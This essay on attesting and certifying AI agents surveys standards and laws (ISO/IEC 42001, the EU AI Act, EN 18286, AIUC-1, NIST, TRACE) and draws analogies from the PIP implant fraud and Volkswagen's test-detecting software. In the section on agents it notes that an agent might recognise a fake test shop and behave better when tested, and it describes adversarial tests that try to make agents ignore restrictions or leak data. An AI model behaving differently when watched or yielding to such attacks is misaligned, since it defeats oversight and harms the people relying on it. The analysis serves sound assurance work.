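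TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors saw a factory that seemed to follow the approved process and a design file that described an acceptable implant, but they couldn't tell from either what PIP was putting into the implants it sold.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV for 40,000 euros, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required of TÜV. The EU court ruled that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to inspect a factory unannounced, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, according to its press release,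 *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, which included establishing whether the certificate could stand.

The duty to act on evidence does patients little good if the auditor announces every visit and never opens an implant, because that auditor probably won't find any.

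The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them. This sent the question back to the national courts, which disagreed (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

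In the meantime, the EU changed the rules for auditors. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. For the riskiest devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a manufacturer buys match the number of devices it makes. A company that bought enough approved silicone for 1,000 implants and sold 10,000 would fail that check even if it had prepared for an inspection.

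The EU may relax some of these rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to reduce the burden on manufacturers, after an evaluation found that the rules had made devices safer but often at disproportionate cost. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), the proposal would limit unannounced audits to "for-cause" visits, for which a notified body would need a reason, such as worrying reports about a device already on sale. Manufacturers with a good record could also have routine audits every two years instead of every year.

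Team-NB (2026), the notified bodies' association, likewise wants surveillance to depend on the device's risk and the manufacturer's record. That would direct auditors' time to the companies most likely to need it. But a company can earn a good record by preparing for announced visits. PIP kept its certificate for years, so its record would have looked good.

### Cars that recognised the test

Emissions regulators tested the product itself. In the standard laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and scaled them back on the road.

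In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed a laboratory test on rollers. The researchers didn't know about the software Volkswagen used to pass that test, but the gap between the laboratory and road measurements was enough to show that something was wrong.

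Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator retested the repaired cars and still found too much nitrogen oxide. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

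The EU had already been developing an on-road test, which became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. A driver takes the car, fitted with portable instruments, through towns and countryside and along motorways. The car must still pass the laboratory test. Since 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market.

More realistic tests are also less exact. Traffic, weather and hills vary, and portable instruments are less precise than those in a laboratory. Regulators therefore let diesel cars on the road emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides at first (168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80), and later reduced the factor to about 1.5. A car that emitted 35 times the limit would have failed under either factor, but one that cheated and exceeded the limit by only half might have passed. A laboratory that tests the purchasing agent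 with real sellers faces the same trade-off, since it can't control what those sellers do.

### Assessing the developer instead of the device

In 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot to find out whether it could test products less and rely partly on an assessment of the developer. The FDA reviews software that works as a medical device, such as an app that helps with a diagnosis, under a law that Congress wrote mainly for hardware. Software developers release updates much more often than hardware makers do.

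FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*, an archived page, describes a design in which the FDA would assess the developer's organisation, decide whether a product needed review before sale, carry out a shorter review if it did, and monitor how the product performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The FDA stopped at nine because US law requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more organisations or people the same questions.

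The FDA first took products it had already reviewed and replaced some of their software documentation with a summary of the developer's appraisal. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), its final report, says reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the developer was precertified or a detailed report. A short summary worked worst because it raised more questions than it answered.

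For new products, the FDA planned to compare its ordinary review with a mock file based on the appraisal, but it found few products to compare. The pilot was limited to one legal route, meant for new types of device. Any special rules the FDA set for a participant's product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. The FDA also couldn't require participants to supply extra information, although they volunteered a good deal.

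Appraisers learned more from figures on complaints, defects and withdrawn releases than from a company's written procedures alone. They collected 250 such measures. But the FDA had deliberately started without fixed criteria, and the early appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

The most important finding for attestation is that an appraisal of how a company develops software can replace only part of a product review. A regulator can reuse that information for many of the company's products instead of examining it afresh each time. But it couldn't replace reviewing each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and the FDA couldn't yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

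The FDA concluded that the programme wasn't practical under existing law. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency of this early on. The pilot is weak evidence either way on whether assessing developers can work. Legal obstacles played a large part in ending it, and the FDA had too few products to test its premise that rigorous development leads to safe and effective software.

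### A seal that the wrong sites wanted

PIP chose and paid TÜV, and a certifier known for surprise visits might have lost customers like PIP to a less strict competitor. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, also earned its money from the companies it certified. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether TRUSTe's seal gave visitors any information about the sites.

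He measured how sites actually behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, shared the address it was given so widely that 485 emails arrived in a week.

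Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 were untrustworthy by this measure, or 5.4%. Among some 528,000 popular sites without it, the figure was 2.5%. Edelman derives the general condition for a seal to be good news. Where s is having the seal and t is being trustworthy,

P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so visitors should have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

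Large commercial sites offer more forms and downloads and so have more ways to fail, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with such features. TRUSTe's members still did worse. But his measure differed from TRUSTe's standard. TRUSTe required a site to disclose what it did with personal data but didn't limit how many emails it sent or what software it offered, so a certified site could still do what its visitors feared.

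Enforcement was weak even for the rules that existed. Sites largely vouched for their own practices. By Edelman's count, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and hadn't required any member to change anything as a result. He found a report of only two revoked certificates in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This doesn't refute Edelman's finding, because a certifier can turn away 12% of applicants, require changes from the rest, and still certify a group of sites that is worse than the general population.

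A competing seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local business bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data (about 1%) were untrustworthy. Three cases are too few to show that strictness worked, and among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though it was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also attracted far fewer customers, had a backlog of applications, and later closed to new applicants.

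### Auditors who no longer depended on the factory

Edelman could only observe a market in which certifiers depended on their customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed such a market in the Indian state of Gujarat, as they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules already looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new licence every two years, could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

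The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left 240 under the old one. They made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
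4. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

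The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firms reported higher pollution under the new system, where they had no customer to please, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

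This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of certified and uncertified websites, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. It doesn't show which change was responsible for the results, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package. They expected the changes to reinforce one another, since a factory can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the results, and checks achieve less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find work. Honest reports also mattered to the factories because the regulator acted on them. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

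### What carries over to agents

It is easier to check an agent against its certificate than an implant. TÜV would have had to cut an implant open to learn what was in it, and the next one made might have been different. Copies of the purchasing agent with the same weights, prompt, tools and memory are the same product. If the hardware's reports are accurate, a seller can check that the agent she is dealing with is the version a laboratory tested, and a vendor can't secretly supply customers with a different one.

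Repeat tests are also cheap. In Gujarat, collecting and analysing the samples for one audit cost around 20,000 rupees, or $400. Suppose a second laboratory reruns 600 of the purchasing agent's 3,000 simulated purchases. The computing would cost about $1.40 at the ordinary GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues measured for a small model. If the agent overspends in 1% of purchases, the rerun has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.99^600) of catching it at least once. A larger model would cost more to test, but most vendors could still afford it.

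Paying laboratories for accuracy would be harder. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the repeat measurement because two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results. Two laboratories can likewise agree on whether a payment exceeded 5,000 euros, but they may honestly disagree about whether a message hinted at the café owner's maximum price. On such questions, a bonus for agreement would reward them for guessing each other's verdicts.

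An on-road test for agents is possible too. A laboratory could hire the purchasing agent through an ordinary account and send it to an online shop that the laboratory secretly runs. But the agent's operator can give a more careful version to a customer it suspects of testing, while Volkswagen couldn't make its cars behave better for particular researchers. Attesting the configuration in each session would expose the switch, but it wouldn't help if the agent itself noticed that the shop was fake.

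The FDA's experience suggests that one appraisal could cover what a vendor's agents have in common, but that someone would still have to test each agent for the behaviour that matters in its job. A vendor with ten agents, for example, may use the same training records, security reviews and release procedures for all of them.

The inspection schedules of older certification schemes don't work for AI agents. An implant stays as the factory made it, so a visit every year or even every five years can still reveal a substitution. A vendor that rewrites the purchasing agent's prompt every week would release 52 versions between two annual audits. Each version reaches every customer at once, so a seller who discovers a sentence that makes the agent overspend can use it against thousands of buyers the same afternoon. The vendor can repair every copy just as quickly, whereas Volkswagen had to recall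 its cars to workshops. But the repaired agent is a new version that nobody has tested.

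## What do present standards and laws certify?

In December 2026, the purchasing agent's vendor could get a certificate for how it manages AI or for the agent itself. If the vendor also sold an agent that screens job applicants, EU law would soon require an assessment of that agent. Most of these certificates and assessments examine how a company works. Where EU law also requires the system to perform well, it mostly lets the company decide what level of performance is sufficient.

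### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to handle AI. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates.

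The certificate confirms that the company has such a process. It doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude, as CEPA points out. AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations, so a customer has to check whether the certified part includes the product it is buying.

Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies, and accreditation bodies check them. In January 2026 the British Standards Institution became the first certifier accredited under the UK accreditation service's ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. A management system certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two.

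If the purchasing agent's vendor applies, the auditor will check that it has identified overspending as a risk, put somebody in charge of it and followed up on complaints. A vendor that has decided to accept overspending in 1 purchase in 100 could still get the certificate if it can show from its records that it followed its own procedure in making that decision and monitors the rate. The seller of the espresso machine would never learn the figure.

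### The dispute over joint certification

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft, describes one way to deal with this weakness, called "joint certification". One certificate would cover the AI system as a product, and another the organisation's management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The drafters recorded several conflicting reactions from colleagues.

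Supporters thought the two certificates together gave the strongest grounds for trust. Others replied that many product certification schemes already examine the manufacturer's management system, so a new label would only confuse the market. The drafters answered that joint certification would go further, because product evaluators would look closely at the controls in the management standard instead of simply accepting the manufacturer's certificate.

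Some colleagues didn't want to rely on management systems at all. They argued that an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so the result may fall short of what others would accept. The vendor that tolerates overspending in 1 purchase in 100 is an example. Joint certification meets this objection only if the product certificate includes a limit chosen by someone other than the vendor. Another complaint was that the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence when the EU was setting its own requirements.

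The draft lists 25 properties that a product certificate might cover, from accuracy and robustness to truthfulness and trustworthiness. Some commenters said evaluating a system for all of them would take far too long. The drafters expected each scheme to pick a few, and said a property would probably have to be removed if nobody could state it as a requirement that an assessor can measure. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can be stated that way, but "trustworthiness" probably can't unless somebody first breaks it down into narrower claims.

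### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates both the organisation and the product. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. Article 15 requires the AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout its life. The Act gives no figure for "appropriate", but it requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

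Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor also sells an agent that shortlists applicants for café jobs. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the vendor couldn't avoid this classification by leaving the final decision to a human manager, or by having one agent read CVs and another score them. If the agents' joint output materially influences the decision, they count as a single system.

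The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the date these rules apply to the recruitment agent from August 2026 to December 2027, because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500 stresses that the new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if some standards are still missing.

### Who assesses the system

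*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) maps the Act's procedures as they stood before the Omnibus. Jacobs, Kuch and their co-authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises certifiers. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, the provider follows the procedure in Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control.

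Under Annex VI, the vendor of the recruitment agent carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the agent as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Authorities can demand the documents later.

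The ISO/IEC draft defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated "fulfilment of specified requirements". It also allows a developer to declare conformity for its own product. The vendor's declaration is therefore an attestation under the draft, but not under the definition that Reid and colleagues use, because a job applicant can rely only on the vendor's word and the threat of penalties if it is false.

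Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. This route applies mainly to biometric systems, such as face recognition. The provider can choose between the two routes if it has fully applied harmonised standards (standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use Annex VII.

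TÜV Rheinland examined much the same things, a quality system and a design file, when it certified PIP's breast implants. But Annex VII gives the notified body stronger powers. It can ask the provider for more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run adequate ones itself. If nothing else is enough, it can get access to the trained model. The certificate it issues for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. The recruitment agent will never go through this assessment, which is the closest the Act comes to independent testing of Annex III systems.

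AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. AI that serves as a safety component of such a product counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment of the product. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this classification doesn't adequately reflect the risks that AI adds. They also doubt that some of the existing procedures are suitable for assessing AI. No assessment procedure for the AI Act's requirements applied to vehicles.

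### EN 18286

A provider that follows a harmonised standard doesn't have to devise its own proof of compliance. It benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). The presumption applies once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

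The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step in demonstrating compliance. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system. Even a vendor that follows the standard fully gets no presumption that its recruitment agent is accurate or robust.

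This also affects face recognition. Providers of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body if no harmonised standard or common specification covers the requirements for the system itself by December 2027, because they will have none to apply in full.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) shows what such a quality system involves. This is the draft that national standards bodies commented on, and the published version may differ in places. The recruitment agent's vendor would have to take these steps.

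1. It states the agent's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee.
2. It turns the legal requirements into requirements for the agent, which must be complete, unambiguous, testable and free of contradictions.
3. It writes reproducible test plans that include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results.
4. Before release, it tests whether the agent meets its specification, and whether that specification suits the purpose.
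5. It identifies each version it releases and keeps track of which companies received it.

The third step covers behaviour, and the vendor chooses the limits. The vendor might require the agent to agree with experienced recruiters on 95% of applications, or on 70%. An auditor of the quality system can check that the vendor set a limit, justified it and tested against it, but the draft contains no figure the auditor could use to say that 70% is too low.

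In the fifth step, the vendor comes close to making a configuration claim. Under the draft, the vendor *shall* be able to identify each version, but it *should* link the version to the particular model inside it. In European standards, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A vendor could therefore comply without recording exactly which model a version ran on, as long as it could trace the version by other means.

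If the vendor rents its model from another company, it has to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor them and keep records of how it verified what they supplied. The draft says little about how to verify a language model that the vendor can reach only over the internet and that may change without notice.

The draft also defines quality more narrowly than ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes what customers expect. In the draft, quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements. The café owner expects her purchasing agent to keep her maximum price secret. Unless a law requires that secrecy, an agent that reveals the price can still meet the draft's definition of quality.

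### General methods and sector thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai think that a general AI standard can't set meaningful limits, because tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors with diagnosis. They propose that general standards specify how to manage risks, run tests and present evidence, and that profiles for particular sectors add the numerical limits. A clinical profile could require a minimum sensitivity on a general robustness test, while a rail profile could set a different threshold for the same test.

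They also want to redefine reproducibility, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. A second laboratory would have to get the same measurements, within stated limits, rather than the same outputs. Suppose one laboratory finds that the purchasing agent overspends in 3 of 1,000 purchases and another finds 5. If the true rate is 4 in 1,000, counts typically vary by about 2 in either direction, so the results agree, even though a standard that required identical transcripts would fail the vendor.

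This division of labour explains why EN 18286 has no thresholds, and it is a sensible way to write standards. But until a profile exists, each provider sets its own threshold. Profiles will also be harder to write for agents than for medical devices, because the same agent may buy coffee machines and book doctor's appointments. Bisconti and Galisai themselves describe methods for evaluating AI as immature, with benchmarks that often reward superficial pattern matching.

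### AIUC-1, a certificate for the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. The company's founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They consulted about 250 security and risk managers, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

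According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that performs these audits, an independent auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC separately tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts before the agent is certified. TecnoAndroid puts the number at about 5,000 tests. Some check whether the agent can be persuaded to ignore its restrictions, and others whether it invents facts or leaks confidential data. AI systems run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check.

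The seller would learn more about behaviour from this certificate than from any other available to the purchasing agent's vendor. How much she learns depends on how many tests cover each kind of behaviour. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 tests try to extract confidential information, and the agent resists every time. If those tests are independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000 for attacks of the same kind. If sellers tried such attacks in 10,000 negotiations, up to 30 could succeed without contradicting the test result. That result would also be weak evidence about honest deals, because attacks aren't a sample of ordinary purchases. An agent might resist every attack and still overspend when a seller quotes a price without tax. The auditor's review of logs helps with this, since logs record what happened with real customers.

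Sensiba says the standard gives companies "independent evidence of how their agents behave in practice", but that independence is limited because AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors. For ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC publish the standard, separate certification bodies do the audits, and accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and full accreditation after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Gujarat's experience with pollution auditors suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

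Use of the standard is small but growing. In November, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). At that time, only a few firms could carry out the audits.

Accountants may help the scheme spread faster. In October, the AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, announced a partnership with AIUC. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, the partners describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of report in which accountants examine a company's controls in areas such as data security (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Like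 the joint certification in the ISO/IEC draft, it includes one examination of the company and another of the agent.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It aims to support industry-developed standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and address agents' security and identity, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The initiative began with a public request for information about security risks. A security executive quoted in the article welcomed the initiative but warned that standards alone won't prevent abuse and that organisations also need to test how agents behave under attack.

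In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover how to tell an agent from a person, grant it permissions, link it to the user it acts for, log what it does, and track where its prompts and data came from. The planned result is a practice guide with working examples from NIST's laboratory.

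The paper asks how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, and whether its identity should be tied to particular hardware. It also asks how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. These are mostly questions about configuration and authority. With the right answers, a company could show that the café owner's agent has permission to spend 5,000 euros and that she granted it.

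The project wouldn't help the seller at first, because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside companies, where the owner can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, and the purchasing agent is one of these to a stranger selling an espresso machine. The paper sets no requirements that an agent could pass or fail, so nobody can certify an agent against it. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary and, as CEPA notes, has no official certificate.

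### A record of what the agent ran

Another kind of evidence describes a particular run of an agent. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation took on a specification called TRACE, which OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes a signed record, backed by secure hardware, of the software that ran, the policies that applied, the types of data involved and the tools the agent used. TRACE builds on the RATS architecture for remote attestation.

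OPAQUE argues that written policies don't prove which controls were still in force while an agent was working. This is a fair criticism of management system certificates, and a hardware-backed record would supply some of the missing evidence. In the espresso sale, it could show that a 5,000 euro limit applied throughout the negotiation, but not that the limit was the right one or that the agent didn't reveal its maximum price. The seller would also get the complete record only after the deal.

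TRACE is a format for evidence, so it doesn't set a standard of conduct either. Its reference software had almost 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. The downloads show interest among developers but don't measure how many agents produce these records.

The table compares what each instrument covers. Only the notified body's assessment and AIUC-1 provide for an outsider to test the system's behaviour. However, the notified body may rely on the provider's own tests if it finds them adequate.

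| Instrument | Object | Evidence | Who checks | Period of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Procedures, risk assessments and records | A private certification body | Normally three years, with surveillance audits |
| AI Act, Annex VI | A high-risk system and its provider's quality system | Technical documentation, including the provider's own tests | The provider | No fixed expiry; a substantial modification requires a new assessment |
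| AI Act, Annex VII | The same | The same, plus further tests if the notified body needs them | A notified body | At most four years for Annex III systems |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management system | Documented procedures, test plans with limits, and results | The provider, or a notified body under Annex VII | The presumption lasts while the EU cites the standard |
| AIUC-1 | An agent or a system of agents | Code, configuration and logs, plus about 5,000 tests | An accredited auditor and AIUC | Set by AIUC |
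| NIST concept paper | Nothing yet; it proposes work on agents' identity and permissions | None | Nobody | None |
| TRACE | One run of an agent | A hardware-backed record of software, policies and tools | Whoever verifies the record | Covers the recorded run only |

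## What should a standard require an attestation to state?

The seller of the espresso machine could not learn from any certificate available in December 2026 which agent she is dealing with, how often it overspends, and whether anything would stop it. A committee that wanted a standard to provide this information would have to decide what an attestation is about, what kind of claim it makes, what evidence it needs, how much the seller gets to see, and who pays if the certificate is false.

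### The object and the kind of claim

An attestation can cover a model, a version of an agent, a running instance or a single action. Certifying a model avoids repeated work, because hundreds of products may share it. For attestations about behaviour, an agent version is a better choice than a model, because a laboratory can test the whole agent, including its prompt and tools. The seller, however, deals with a running instance, which has its own memory and permissions. Checking a single action doesn't require predicting behaviour, but it works only for harms that someone can define in a rule.

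A standard can let different claims cover different things, as long as each claim names what it covers. For example, "The purchasing agent keeps prices secret" could describe the version a laboratory tested in March or a copy that has since saved notes on forty purchases. Certifying agents separately doesn't certify the group. If the purchasing agent gets its shipping quotes from another agent, the pair needs its own test. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* explains that the classical way of combining guarantees assumes that a component always responds to the same message in the same way, an assumption that language models don't meet.

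Process claims can indicate risks that nobody thought to test for, configuration claims are easy to renew, and property claims let vendors build the agent however they like.

### Evidence

For conventional software, a certifier can define a property first and decide later how to check it. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* that for machine learning the definition has to include the check. Whether a malware detector is "robust", for example, depends on how the tester disguises the malware. A standard that followed this advice wouldn't accept the claim "keeps the maximum price secret" unless it also named the test, including the simulated seller.

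The standard also has to specify who produces the evidence. A vendor's own declaration costs little and may be enough for a small purchase. For a larger one, the seller could reasonably ask for an independent laboratory's result, a hardware-signed test or records of real purchases.

### Disclosure

If the vendor published its prompt, the test and every transcript, anyone could look for mistakes, but rivals and sellers could exploit the information. An attestation that states only "pass" keeps this information private and is easy for the seller's software to read, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to failing or how many earlier versions failed.

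Publishing a number that readers can't check is only a little better. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its models' scores, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the scores come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

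*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible compromise. Two parties jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads all of one party's records, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports its answers and how adequate its access was. The records are then deleted from its servers. The seller could use such an auditor to find out how many versions of the purchasing agent failed before one passed. Forethought considers the idea technically difficult because the most useful forms would need very high reliability.

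Until such auditors exist, a certificate could at least give the result, the number of trials, the number of earlier attempts, the test conditions and the hash of the tested version. This would let the seller judge the result without seeing the prompt.

### Responsibility for a false certificate

The best argument for holding the vendor responsible is that the vendor controls the agent and knows when it changes, while the operator decides which jobs to give it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a Vietnamese bank that tested an agent for screening new customers. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Vietnamese law holds the bank, not the vendor, liable for such a miss, so the bank has a strong reason to demand evidence before deploying an agent.

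An issuer that has to pay for false certificates will check more carefully. But if it had to pay for every bad deal, it would charge high fees or certify only trivial claims. The standard therefore has to define when a certificate is false. One purchase above the limit doesn't refute a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 purchases exceed it. Thirty in 10,000 would be strong evidence against the claim, though the issuer could reply that the vendor had changed the agent.

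A workable division would make the issuer responsible for running the stated test on the stated version and reporting every attempt, the vendor for supplying that version, and the operator for using it within the stated conditions. Writing this down in advance could avoid the kind of litigation that followed the PIP fraud.

### Three designs for the purchasing agent

The simplest design covers configuration only. Just before the sale, the seller's software checks a fresh hardware report against a list of approved hashes.

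A second design includes only test results. A laboratory certifies that the product didn't overspend in 3,000 simulated purchases or reveal its maximum price in 3,000 simulated negotiations. By the 3/n rule, each failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 for cases like those in the test. The certificate contains no hashes, so the seller can't tell whether the tested version is the one making her an offer.

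The third design ties the same results to the hashes of the tested version and repeats the hardware check before the sale. It also adds a separate payment program that blocks any payment that would take the total above 5,000 euros. The hardware report covers this program, and the agent has no other way to pay.

| Fault | Configuration only | Test results only | Combination with an enforced limit |
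|---|---|---|---|
| The operator swaps the prompt | Catches it if the swap comes before the check | Misses it | Catches it if the swap comes before the check; prevents overspending in any case |
| The model inherited a bad trait in training | Misses it, because the trait is in the approved weights | Catches it only if a test brings it out | Same as tests alone, but prevents overspending |
| The seller creates a situation that nobody tested | Misses it | Misses it | Prevents overspending; misses a leaked price |
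| The agent's memory contains a harmful note | Misses it, unless the hash covers memory | Misses it if the note is newer than the test | Prevents overspending; misses a leaked price |
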